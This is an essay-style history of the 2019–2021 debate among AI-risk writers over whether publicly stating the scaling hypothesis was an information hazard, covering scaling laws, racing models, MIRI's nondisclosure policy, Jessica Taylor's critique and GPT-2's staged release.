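# The debate over openly stating the scaling hypothesis, 2019–2021

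## What language-model scaling is, and why some wanted it kept quiet

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks, made large enough and trained on enough varied data, will reach general intelligence. It became a live question in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2. Over the next three years, OpenAI and its competitors built far larger programs of the same kind, which kept gaining abilities. Many people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI came to think the hypothesis might be true, but they disagreed about whether to say so publicly. Some feared that a clear statement would push Google, its subsidiary DeepMind and other companies into a race, in which each would sacrifice safety for speed to avoid being overtaken. Others answered that the companies already knew, or that people working on safety needed to hear it.

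### Language models and their size

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It computes each prediction through a long series of arithmetic operations that use a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the network, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, but this number isn't comparable between dense and sparse models, because a dense model uses all its parameters on every input while a sparse one uses only a fraction.

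Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper central to the technical case for scaling, puts it at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, therefore needs about ten times the compute and costs more to train. The paper measures compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

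The prediction error, or loss, measures how poorly the model predicted the real text. The model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that did come next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is one bit, and if it gave the token one chance in 256, the loss is eight bits.

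Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020, revised since) describes how a model's text changes as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned the frequency of letters and spaces has a loss of about 5, and one that can spell and punctuate has a loss of 3 or 4, though its output is still gibberish. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. People guessing the next character score about 0.7.

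The late gains in loss are tiny in absolute terms. Branwen's example is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that always predicts the right pronoun beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. So a model can gain what a reader would call understanding while its loss barely changes.

### A measured curve and a claim about where it leads

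A scaling law is a measured formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the quantity being increased, *L*∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, and α sets how quickly the loss falls towards that floor as *C* grows. For language models α is small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a version without the floor, found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten doublings make a model about a thousand times larger but still leave about 60 per cent of the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fairly describes this as diminishing returns. Scaling was attractive because the returns were regular. A lab could train a set of small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss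 of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The scaling hypothesis goes well beyond that line. As Branwen states it, intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences at a large enough scale. He calls this the strong form and attributes a weaker one to DeepMind.

One could accept every point on the graph and still reject the hypothesis, partly because the line might bend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of bending in their data, but they wrote that the trend must level off eventually, since no predictor can remove all the uncertainty in natural language. They also said they had no solid theory of why the law held. *From Approximation to Emergence* still treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, valid only over the range where it was measured.

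Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on tasks that matter, though they suspected that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. The loss curve also does not show which abilities will appear, or when. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was capable of few-shot learning, meaning it could take on a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Branwen calls this meta-learning, and he knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that it would appear at that size.

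Branwen raised further doubts himself. Reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it, a model might use up its capacity on surface facts, or abstraction might require a different design. He answered that predicting text as well as a person does would require understanding it as well as a person does. That may be right about the end point, but it doesn't show what it would take to get there, and he conceded that for years the argument had seemed to him something like a magic trick. GPT-3 persuaded him, because it was far larger than earlier models and its results still fell on the forecast line. In 2020, then, the evidence for the scaling law was strong over the measured range, and the hypothesis was a bet on extrapolating it beyond that range.

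### Timelines and alignment

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work or transform the economy. If the scaling hypothesis is true, most of what remains is buying chips and collecting text, so the wait could be short, whereas if it is false, progress still depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule. The wait could be even shorter if there is an overhang, meaning that much more powerful AI is already affordable but hasn't been built, mainly because nobody has decided to pay for it.

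Paul Christiano is a central figure in AI alignment, which he defines in *AI alignment topics*, a note on what research he wanted to fund, as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". He completed a doctorate in learning theory, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language-model alignment team, before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

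In 2016 Christiano argued that general AI might be built by extending existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this prosaic AI, put its chance above 10 per cent, and thought nobody knew how to align such a system. Work on that problem is called prosaic alignment, and it has the practical advantage that researchers can start with methods that already exist. Some others, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that later kept much of its research private, thought aligning such a system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

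Work on the safety of existing methods was already under way, and some of the people who worried about scaling also measured it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems concerning accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its co-authors included Christiano and people at Google Brain and OpenAI. By 2020 its lead author, Dario Amodei, was at OpenAI and had co-authored the scaling-law paper, which thanks Christiano for discussion and feedback.

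### The labs and the forums

Four laboratories recur in the debate. OpenAI, in San Francisco, built the GPT models. Google Brain was Google's in-house deep-learning group. DeepMind, in London, had belonged to Google since 2014 and was best known for programs that play games such as Go. Facebook AI Research (FAIR) was Facebook's research arm.

Branwen's essay contains the most quoted sketch of the labs' attitudes, though it is partisan. He wrote that OpenAI was betting like a start-up on a truth that others did not accept. He considered Google Brain too practical and short-term for such speculation. DeepMind, in his account, expected to find the right algorithms piece by piece, guided by the brain, and would scale up a method only after showing that it worked. He dismissed FAIR as uninterested. Branwen was an outsider inferring these attitudes from the labs' publications and their staff's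 public statements.

The argument took place mostly on a few websites. LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning and AI risk that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical alignment research. Gwern.net is Branwen's personal site, where he revises his essays for years after posting them. Lab employees read and wrote on the forums, so a post meant for colleagues worried about the labs could also reach the labs.

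### The case for silence

Readers of these sites already had a name for this problem, "information hazard." Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance of its spreading, when that information could do harm or help someone do harm. The AI Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012), a wiki entry older than the forum itself, cited Bostrom.

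Two of Nick Bostrom's types of information hazard matter most for scaling. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without details, because a capable developer can work them out. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can be enough to prompt others to copy it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public.

Applied to scaling, the general argument for silence goes like this:

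1. Making language models larger works, and at least one lab with the money and hardware to do it has not acted on that.
2. Someone says so publicly and persuasively, and the lab comes to believe it.
3. The lab spends much more on large models.
4. Its competitors notice and do the same.
5. Powerful AI arrives sooner, with less safety work done, and each lab has more reason to drop any precaution that costs time.

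Branwen's essay quotes a passage by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that closely fits the first two steps. Wiener held that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to solving it. The parallel is imperfect because the bomb was a demonstration, while an essay is only an argument. For scaling, the demonstration was GPT-3, which OpenAI provided itself. After OpenAI published its scaling curves in January 2020, an outside commentator could add little except attention. Bostrom calls the risk of drawing attention to known information an attention hazard, but this is a weaker charge than revealing a secret.

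The last step has some formal support. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

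Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a sliver ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s·e*. The cut also adds a risk ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety where that exceeds 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* set to 1, each team picks *s* = ½, and disaster is as likely as not. If each team then learns its own capability, the formulas give a two-in-three chance of disaster. Across the whole model, ignorance is never the more dangerous state.

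Armstrong and colleagues remark that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this ignorance, since they knew their resources but not which routes led to AI. A convincing statement that scaling works would end that ignorance. But the model supports only part of the argument for silence. It doesn't include the passage of time, so it cannot represent lost time. It also fixes each team's capability in advance, whereas the fear about scaling was that labs would buy more capability.

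The argument also depends on there being a lab that could scale but is not convinced it should. Branwen said Google Brain and DeepMind were such labs, with the hardware, budgets and people but not the vision. If he was right, his essay was about as hazardous as an essay on this subject could be. The current version of the essay, though, says he expected few organisations to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

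### The case for speaking

The opposite argument starts from a different guess about who is uninformed:

1. Making language models larger works, and the labs able to do it know this already or will soon learn it from their own experiments.
2. The people who have not taken it in are alignment researchers and those who fund them.
3. Someone says so publicly and persuasively, and these people shorten their timelines.
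4. Researchers turn to the kind of model that the labs are building, and money follows them.
5. When powerful AI arrives, more of the safety work fits it.

Christiano's funding note uses the term "differential progress" for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. By that standard, publicly stating the scaling hypothesis can be worthwhile even if it speeds the labs up a little. The argument is weaker if MIRI's pessimists were right that alignment is infeasible, because alerting researchers to the problem would then do less good, though it might still persuade someone to slow down.

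Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work and posted it online, partly because talented people prefer employers who let them publish. Since labs published so readily, secrets about general methods were unlikely to last long. But Bostrom worried that openness about science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race between labs so close that none could win while using a safety method that caused delay. He favoured partial openness, enough for outsiders to help with a project's safety and oversee its plans.

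The racing model drew a reply too, though after the period of the debate. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, drops the assumption that the more capable team always wins. In its model, when luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains too little to justify the risk of an accident, and revealing capabilities is safer than keeping them private. Public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous condition only when a lead in capability reliably brings victory. Anyone who believes firmly in scaling has less reason to rely on this result, because if spending raises capability predictably, luck plays a much smaller part in the race.

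Keeping an idea quiet can also do harm. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because a rival who notices the attempt will infer that the idea is valuable. *AI race*, a wiki article on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, adds that a culture of secrecy can keep rival teams from trusting one another. It also suggests that public talk of a winner-take-all race may be hazardous. This concern applies to people who describe such a race when arguing for silence.

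Critics on LessWrong also objected on principle to keeping quiet. They called it an appeal to consequences to decide whether to state something based on its effects rather than its truth, and they thought this corrosive in a community that existed to reason well. Bostrom had anticipated this objection with his idea of a "norm hazard". He described the risk that fragile norms of truthfulness will give way once people allow themselves convenient exceptions. He thought this was perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising policy of openness, and noted that the argument itself appeals to an information hazard.

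## 2017–2021: Silence about AI timelines and the charge that it was dishonest

By the time GPT-3 appeared, many people who worried about AI risk already avoided publicly discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and others had called this dishonest. Both positions took shape between 2017 and 2019, before the forums argued much about language models. People were then discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

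### Why Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) addressed people who wanted a clear sign that AGI was near before they would work on its safety. He compared them to the subjects of a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky interpreted this as a fear of looking foolish in front of others. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that there would be many disputable signs of approaching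 AGI but no such shared signal.

Yudkowsky thought experts' forecasts could not serve as the alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years off or two, though he did not claim that such forecasts are always wrong. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, so an expert with average knowledge learns little about it from being stumped. Experts also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have now. Based on an informal Twitter poll, Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks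 about five years earlier.

He also doubted that the confident forecasts came from any worked-out model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other suggested a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a new method had reached about 70 per cent.

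His other evidence was a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. Respondents who estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. Those who estimated the same for every *task* gave a 50 per cent chance within 44. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving whatever answer seemed socially desirable. Commenters under the essay offered a more mundane explanation. Before the first group reached the question about all occupations, they had already dated the automation of several particular ones, including one they expected to fall especially late. Having put the hard cases decades away, they had to put the automation of all occupations even later to be consistent. This explanation still makes the forecasts look flimsy, but it doesn't involve social pressure.

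Another commenter, who expected AGI to arrive later than Yudkowsky did, granted that a lab might have a secret lead but thought the point was not probabilistic enough, because seeing no evidence of such a lead is still weak evidence against it.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had persuaded Yudkowsky that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected. He did not predict that scale would be enough, though, and wrote that AlphaGo's method "obviously" did not scale to AGI. His essay set out no policy of secrecy about routes to AGI. He mentioned publishing them only in an aside, where he wrote that the leading project might publish its theories before proving them, "although I hope not". He did want safety ideas published, and advised anyone who was postponing alignment work to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could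 and to publish it, if only on Facebook.

If only people inside the leading project can see AGI coming, and they ought to keep their theories to themselves, then outsiders have to take any claim of inside knowledge on trust. Yudkowsky did not claim inside knowledge, and he thought nobody could predict the date far in advance. But readers he persuaded had good reason to discount public scepticism, and they had no public way to check whether insiders' alarm was justified.

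### MIRI closes its research

*MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* referred donors to the fire-alarm essay for MIRI's new view of the strategic landscape, and announced that MIRI was starting to explore new lines of research. A year later, Nate Soares (2018) wrote on MIRI's behalf in *2018 update* that its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that this policy applied to its research overall.

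The research aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which means getting to the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares could not tell what else such work might lead to. MIRI's insights might turn out like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It shows how large an error might be but makes no computation faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread insights of that kind as widely as possible. They might also turn out like probability theory, which cannot sort cat pictures on its own but which the people who discovered machine learning relied on. Insights of that kind might help others build powerful AI sooner without making it any safer. Because it is very hard to know in advance which kind an insight will prove to be, Soares favoured delaying their release, possibly for a very long time.

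Soares also gave a psychological reason. MIRI's researchers avoided ideas whose uses they had not yet thought through, and so stayed out of a wide area that might contain most of the important ones. They reported thinking more freely once MIRI set up retreats and rooms where ideas would stay private. There they could develop an idea and show it to colleagues before anyone had to decide whether a worry about it was justified, even when the worry later looked silly. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares thought they would get little from half-formed thoughts. He compared these to Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until Maxwell had turned them into equations.

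The evidence for the gain in free thinking came from the reports of MIRI's own researchers, including Soares. He acknowledged this, and wrote that he was explaining how he thought about the decision without trying to compel agreement. He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere, it would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

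The policy applied to MIRI's search for new foundations for optimisation, not to language models. MIRI wanted an alternative to the gradient-descent methods that labs use to train neural networks, and it wrote much of its code in Haskell, which few machine-learning engineers use. Soares noted that his main worry shrinks if AGI is close, because MIRI's results would then have little time to influence anyone's capabilities research. He kept the policy because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and he did not want a course that was safe only if they were short. So the reasons for withholding unpublished mathematics don't transfer easily to discussing a trend in papers that OpenAI had already posted. But the presumption behind them is easier to apply to such a discussion, since Soares described many insights near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and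 anyone who held an essay about scaling to that standard would not publish it.

### Taylor's charge

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked this kind of reticence in *The AI Timelines Scam*, a LessWrong essay of July 2019. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI was probably coming within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague she told about this called it "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. MIRI's own public statement was weaker, as Soares had said only that many of its staff found short timelines at least plausible.

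Taylor then argued that people raising money gain when others believe AGI is near, because a project looks more valuable if it might succeed soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and many observers considered it a failure by 2013.

People also gain by warning of a rival. Taylor cited the "missile gap", the US Air Force's false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons. She also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a 1982 government programme to build intelligent machines through parallel logic programming. It frightened American companies into forming a consortium and helped prompt a large Defense Department programme. When the Japanese project wound down in 1992 with its main goals unmet, some American computer scientists said privately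 that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government support. Taylor had heard a similar argument in recent conversations about AI risk. People said that others, whether DeepMind or China, would build AGI carelessly, so "we" had to build it first and discuss strategy in private so that the others did not get ideas. She thought such claims had little evidence and that exaggerating them would leave a community less able to recognise a real threat.

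Taylor then turned to how the field treats its critics. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI techniques of the day could not reach general intelligence, and by his account colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. In 2018 the researcher Gary Marcus pointed to signs that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now shared his doubts about whether deep learning could reason. Several researchers replied that everyone already knew this, that Marcus had offered no solution of his own, or that he should have gone through academic conferences instead of the press. Taylor thought that if a field demands a rival solution from every critic, exaggerated claims will go unchallenged.

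The last part of her argument concerned secrecy. A "well-reputed person in the AI risk space", whom she did not name, had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments on timelines, on the grounds that getting people to think them through might bring AGI sooner. On her account, people with an interest in short timelines could withhold the evidence for them and also ask doubters not to publish the evidence against them.

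She qualified her argument. She was not certain that AGI would take more than twenty years. She allowed that some researchers might have private evidence that it would come sooner, though she thought this unlikely. She attributed most of the distortion to motivated reasoning rather than conscious lying.

Taylor's historical cases support her claim about incentives more than her claim about secrecy. The Human Brain Project and the Fifth Generation project made their promises in public, and outsiders noticed when they fell short, which is evidence that open forecasts get corrected but not that any particular closed forecast was false. The Marcus episode is her weakest example, since some of his critics agreed with him about deep learning's limits and were themselves promoting long timelines, as Taylor conceded in notes she added to the post. The post contains almost no technical argument. Taylor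 left that to Marcus, saying that she had little to add and that she would have written a very different post, or none, if she had found the case for AGI soon convincing. Ten months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which gave the other side a technical argument that anyone could read.

The commenter who replied most directly was wary of using "lie" or "scam" for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning, and thought Taylor shifted between accusations of dishonesty and of bias throughout. He expected that she would be offended if he called her a liar and then said he only meant that she probably had some bias, like everyone else. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but argued that a biased source can still be right. He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked in non-profits, while many of those Taylor criticised were professors.

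His objection to the word is fair, and Taylor partly concedes it in the qualifications. The remark about non-profits is less convincing, because non-profits also raise money, and Soares had just told MIRI's donors that they would find its work harder to judge.

One reader who later nominated the essay in a retrospective on 2019 posts found it useful but thought it did not support its hypothesis very well. Another, who had argued against parts of it at the time, credited it with starting several months of discussion about how people should speak when their words have consequences.

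### May a true claim be out of bounds?

Taylor continued that discussion in *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019), which grew out of a comment she had written on LessWrong. She was exasperated that the point was even up for debate. In the dialogue, Carter is in the town square discussing a charity named People Against Drowning Puppies. The charity reports that it spent $1.2 million and saved 2,170 puppies, or one for every $553. After talking to former employees, Carter calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn objects that he should not say so because it will have bad consequences.

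Jeff Kaufman's *Appeals to Consequences* (2019) distinguished two meanings of the phrase. It usually refers to the fallacy of concluding that a claim is false because it would be bad if it were true. Taylor used it more broadly, to cover the argument that one should not *say* something because saying it would do harm. Someone could want silence about scaling without committing the fallacy, because they could think the scaling hypothesis was true and want to keep quiet about it for that very reason. The dispute was over whether a forum devoted to working out what is true could let its members ask one another for that kind of silence.

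A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Dialogue* thought Taylor's example was misleading. Publicising the charity's real figures plainly has good consequences, because a culture that cares whether organisations work is worth far more than one charity's income this year. Someone who weighed the consequences properly would therefore tell Carter to speak up. The example shows only that Quinn weighed them badly, not that weighing them is a mistake. A harder test would be a true claim that does more harm than good when people hear it, which is what the advocates of silence believed about scaling.

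Another commenter proposed a compromise. When someone objects to saying X, the participants could first settle whether saying it is a good idea and then return to X, or the speaker could use a stock reply declining to discuss the matter further. The other side replied that this "makes silencing way too easy", because an objector could stop the conversation about X just by starting an argument about harm, without winning it or even believing it. This side accepted some limits on speech, including rules against personal insults, and did not want to ban the question of whether to say X. It objected to people raising that question in the middle of a discussion where X was relevant, as though it were an argument against X.

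In this form, the principle tells people when to argue about harm, but doesn't oblige them to publish everything they know. A researcher would break it by answering a posted argument about timelines with a complaint that it was posted, but not by privately asking a friend not to post an essay. Critics on the forum nonetheless invoked the principle more broadly in the debate over scaling, including about OpenAI in August 2020.

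In October 2021, Taylor wrote a LessWrong post about her time at and around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that ran workshops on reasoning and shared people with MIRI. She said she had been steered away from a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because a real conversation among rationalists, as LessWrong's readers often call themselves, would supposedly make AI come sooner. This appears to be the episode she had mentioned in 2019. She pointed readers to forecasting work she had since published, which she said resembled the abandoned post, and invited them to judge how dangerous it was. People from both organisations joined the comment thread, but most of it was about the organisations' culture, not timelines.

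### What silence buys and what it costs

The benefits of secrecy are hard to measure, because if MIRI prevented some harm by withholding a result, nobody outside MIRI would know. Soares cited no such case. This does not count against him, since prevention usually leaves no visible evidence, but it means that donors and colleagues have to judge the policy by its reasoning.

These same threads show the benefits of openness. Commenters who knew the order of the questions in Grace and colleagues' survey explained it better than Yudkowsky had. Taylor misjudged one of Marcus's critics, and the critic's reply gave her the context she needed to correct the mistake. Both errors were small, and neither invalidated its author's argument. But a closed group has fewer readers to catch such mistakes, and a comparable mistake in a forecast of AGI could misdirect a great deal of money and several careers.

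In principle, forecasters can sometimes make testable predictions without revealing how to build the AI they expect. Yudkowsky asked the panel for a concrete prediction about what AI would be unable to do in two years, which panelists could give without explaining how anyone would do it. An organisation with secret reasons for expecting AGI could publish dated predictions of that kind for outsiders to check. This works best when the evidence for a forecast is separate from the instructions for bringing it about. With scaling they are nearly the same thing, since anyone who says they expect AI soon because larger models keep improving has also described how to build it.

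## 2019: GPT-2 and the first public claims that scale was enough

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and declined in the same post to release it, saying that people might misuse it. The refusal got most of the attention, but OpenAI also stated plainly in the post that larger models of this kind would probably do better.

### What was new in GPT-2

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. Its predecessor, GPT-1 (2018), had less than a tenth of the parameters and training data. Both were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models since. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists only modest changes to the design, such as doubling the length of text the model could take into account from 512 tokens to 1,024.

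The bigger change was in how OpenAI used the model. Researchers trained GPT-1 on raw text and then on labelled examples of each task they wanted it to do. Radford and colleagues dropped the second step, reasoning that a large and varied body of text already contains examples of many tasks. For example, an article might quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model has to learn something about translation to predict the English well. To collect such text, they followed Reddit links that had earned at least three points, which they took as a sign that somebody had found the pages worth reading. This gave them about 8 million documents.

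GPT-2 could attempt a task presented in a prompt without any training on that particular task. Given a passage and questions about it, the model scored 55 on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, matching or beating three of the four systems in the comparison without using the test's 127,000 training examples. GPT-2 also set records for predicting text on seven of eight standard datasets. The exception was a dataset whose sentences had been shuffled, which left no long passages for the model to use.

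GPT-2 still fell short of specialised systems in translation, summarisation and question answering. It scored 70.7 per cent on Winograd schemas, below the threshold that one of Yudkowsky's panelists had set in 2017. People score above 92 per cent.

The experiment that mattered most for the later debate compared models of different sizes. Radford and colleagues trained four models on the same text, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the second was the size of the largest version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. One test, LAMBADA, measures how often a model predicts the last word of a passage, chosen so that a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. Accuracy rose with each size, from 46.0 per cent to 55.5, 60.1 and 63.2.

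Radford and colleagues described the gains across tasks as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of a model's size added about the same amount to its score. Some tests fit this pattern less closely. On LAMBADA, a doubling added about six points between the two smallest models, four between the middle two and three between the largest two. On one part of a test made from children's books, the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest.

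Other evidence suggested that the trend would continue. Even the largest model underfit its training text, meaning it had not yet captured all the patterns there, and the models' predictions on text held back from training were still improving with more training. But the four models, the largest thirteen times the size of the smallest, couldn't show how far the trend would go. Eleven months later, OpenAI published a formula for the trend in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models."

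### The staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding its larger models because people might use them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing. In February OpenAI released only the smallest model, with code for generating text from it, and also withheld the training data and training code.

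OpenAI expected some researchers to be able to reproduce the work, but thought that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss what to publish. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it settled on a "staged release", leaving time after each model for people to study its effects.

| Date in 2019 | Model that OpenAI made public | Models still withheld |
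|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters | 345 million, 762 million, 1.5 billion |
| May | 345 million | 762 million and 1.5 billion, which OpenAI shared with selected partners |
| August | 762 million (774 million by OpenAI's corrected count) | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | None |

By May OpenAI believed that many others could already train something like the 345-million-parameter model, so withholding it had little benefit. It published about 250,000 output samples from each version of the model to help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. A commenter on the blog Slate Star Codex had already doubted that detection would work in the long run, because anyone with a good detector can use it to train a generator that evades it. Another commenter asked why spam filters had done so well if that was true.

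Some other developers followed OpenAI's example and withheld their models. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar model, Grover, and studied how to detect their output. Connor Leahy, a student who trained a replica of GPT-2, also decided that summer not to release it.

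Many machine-learning researchers disliked the policy. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. The second charge is stronger, because outsiders had neither the largest model nor its training data and so could not check its results. How much fear was justified depended on how good the model was, and OpenAI's description was measured. It said that a good sample usually took several tries, and that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. It also said that the model could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes made factual errors, such as writing about fires burning under water.

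### What OpenAI did not withhold

OpenAI withheld the model itself but published almost everything a competent rival would need to decide whether to build a bigger model. The paper gave the dimensions of all four networks, the method of collecting the text, and the scores at each size. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data", and added that others had published similar hypotheses. It presented this as a hypothesis about tasks such as translation and summarisation, and made no claim about general intelligence.

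Lay readers could understand the point without reading the paper. In latkes's MetaFilter thread *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), opened on the evening of the announcement, one person found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea".

In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld a tool that might do harm but risked an idea hazard by making the general idea public. OpenAI did consider whether to restrict research as well as models, but wrote that the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research in general, so nobody could control them "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". OpenAI treated slower progress as a drawback of secrecy, while the people who later wanted silence about scaling thought it was the main thing secrecy could achieve.

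### Alexander: GPT-2 as a step toward general intelligence

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist readers, saw more significance in GPT-2 than OpenAI claimed in its announcement. His post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* started from a neuroscience theory that the brain is largely a prediction machine, which builds a model of the world so that it can constantly guess what it will sense next. GPT-2 also learned by predicting, and Alexander thought a program couldn't model language well without modelling the world that the language describes.

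Alexander's evidence was the model's writing. Given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs, GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and ended with speeches about a hard-won victory. It was also inconsistent about who was in the battle and whether there was one Ring or two. Alexander thought this resembled a dream and offered several explanations, two of which he admitted he did not fully understand. The simplest was that bad prediction machines produce output like this, whether they are sleeping brains or undersized networks. He suggested that the best AI of 2019 was about as good as a brain running at 5 per cent of capacity.

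A machine-learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was just a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander's reply became his second post, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". He agreed with the description but said it fitted people too. He compared it to plagiarism, where a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and the best one keeps only the underlying concept, which nobody calls plagiarism. GPT-2 had reduced many fantasy battles to the concept of a fantasy battle and built a new one from it. He argued that people do the same but blend more finely. GPT-2 had also gained some ability to translate and summarise without being taught, and he thought reasoning might likewise emerge from prediction in a stronger system.

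*GPT-2* (2019), a blog post of 10 March, rejected Alexander's argument, describing it as a linear extrapolation from GPT-2 to general intelligence. Its writer expected AI to develop as the brain had, with a separate network design for each kind of task, and thought that text can be a real intervention in human affairs only if its producer has interests of their own.

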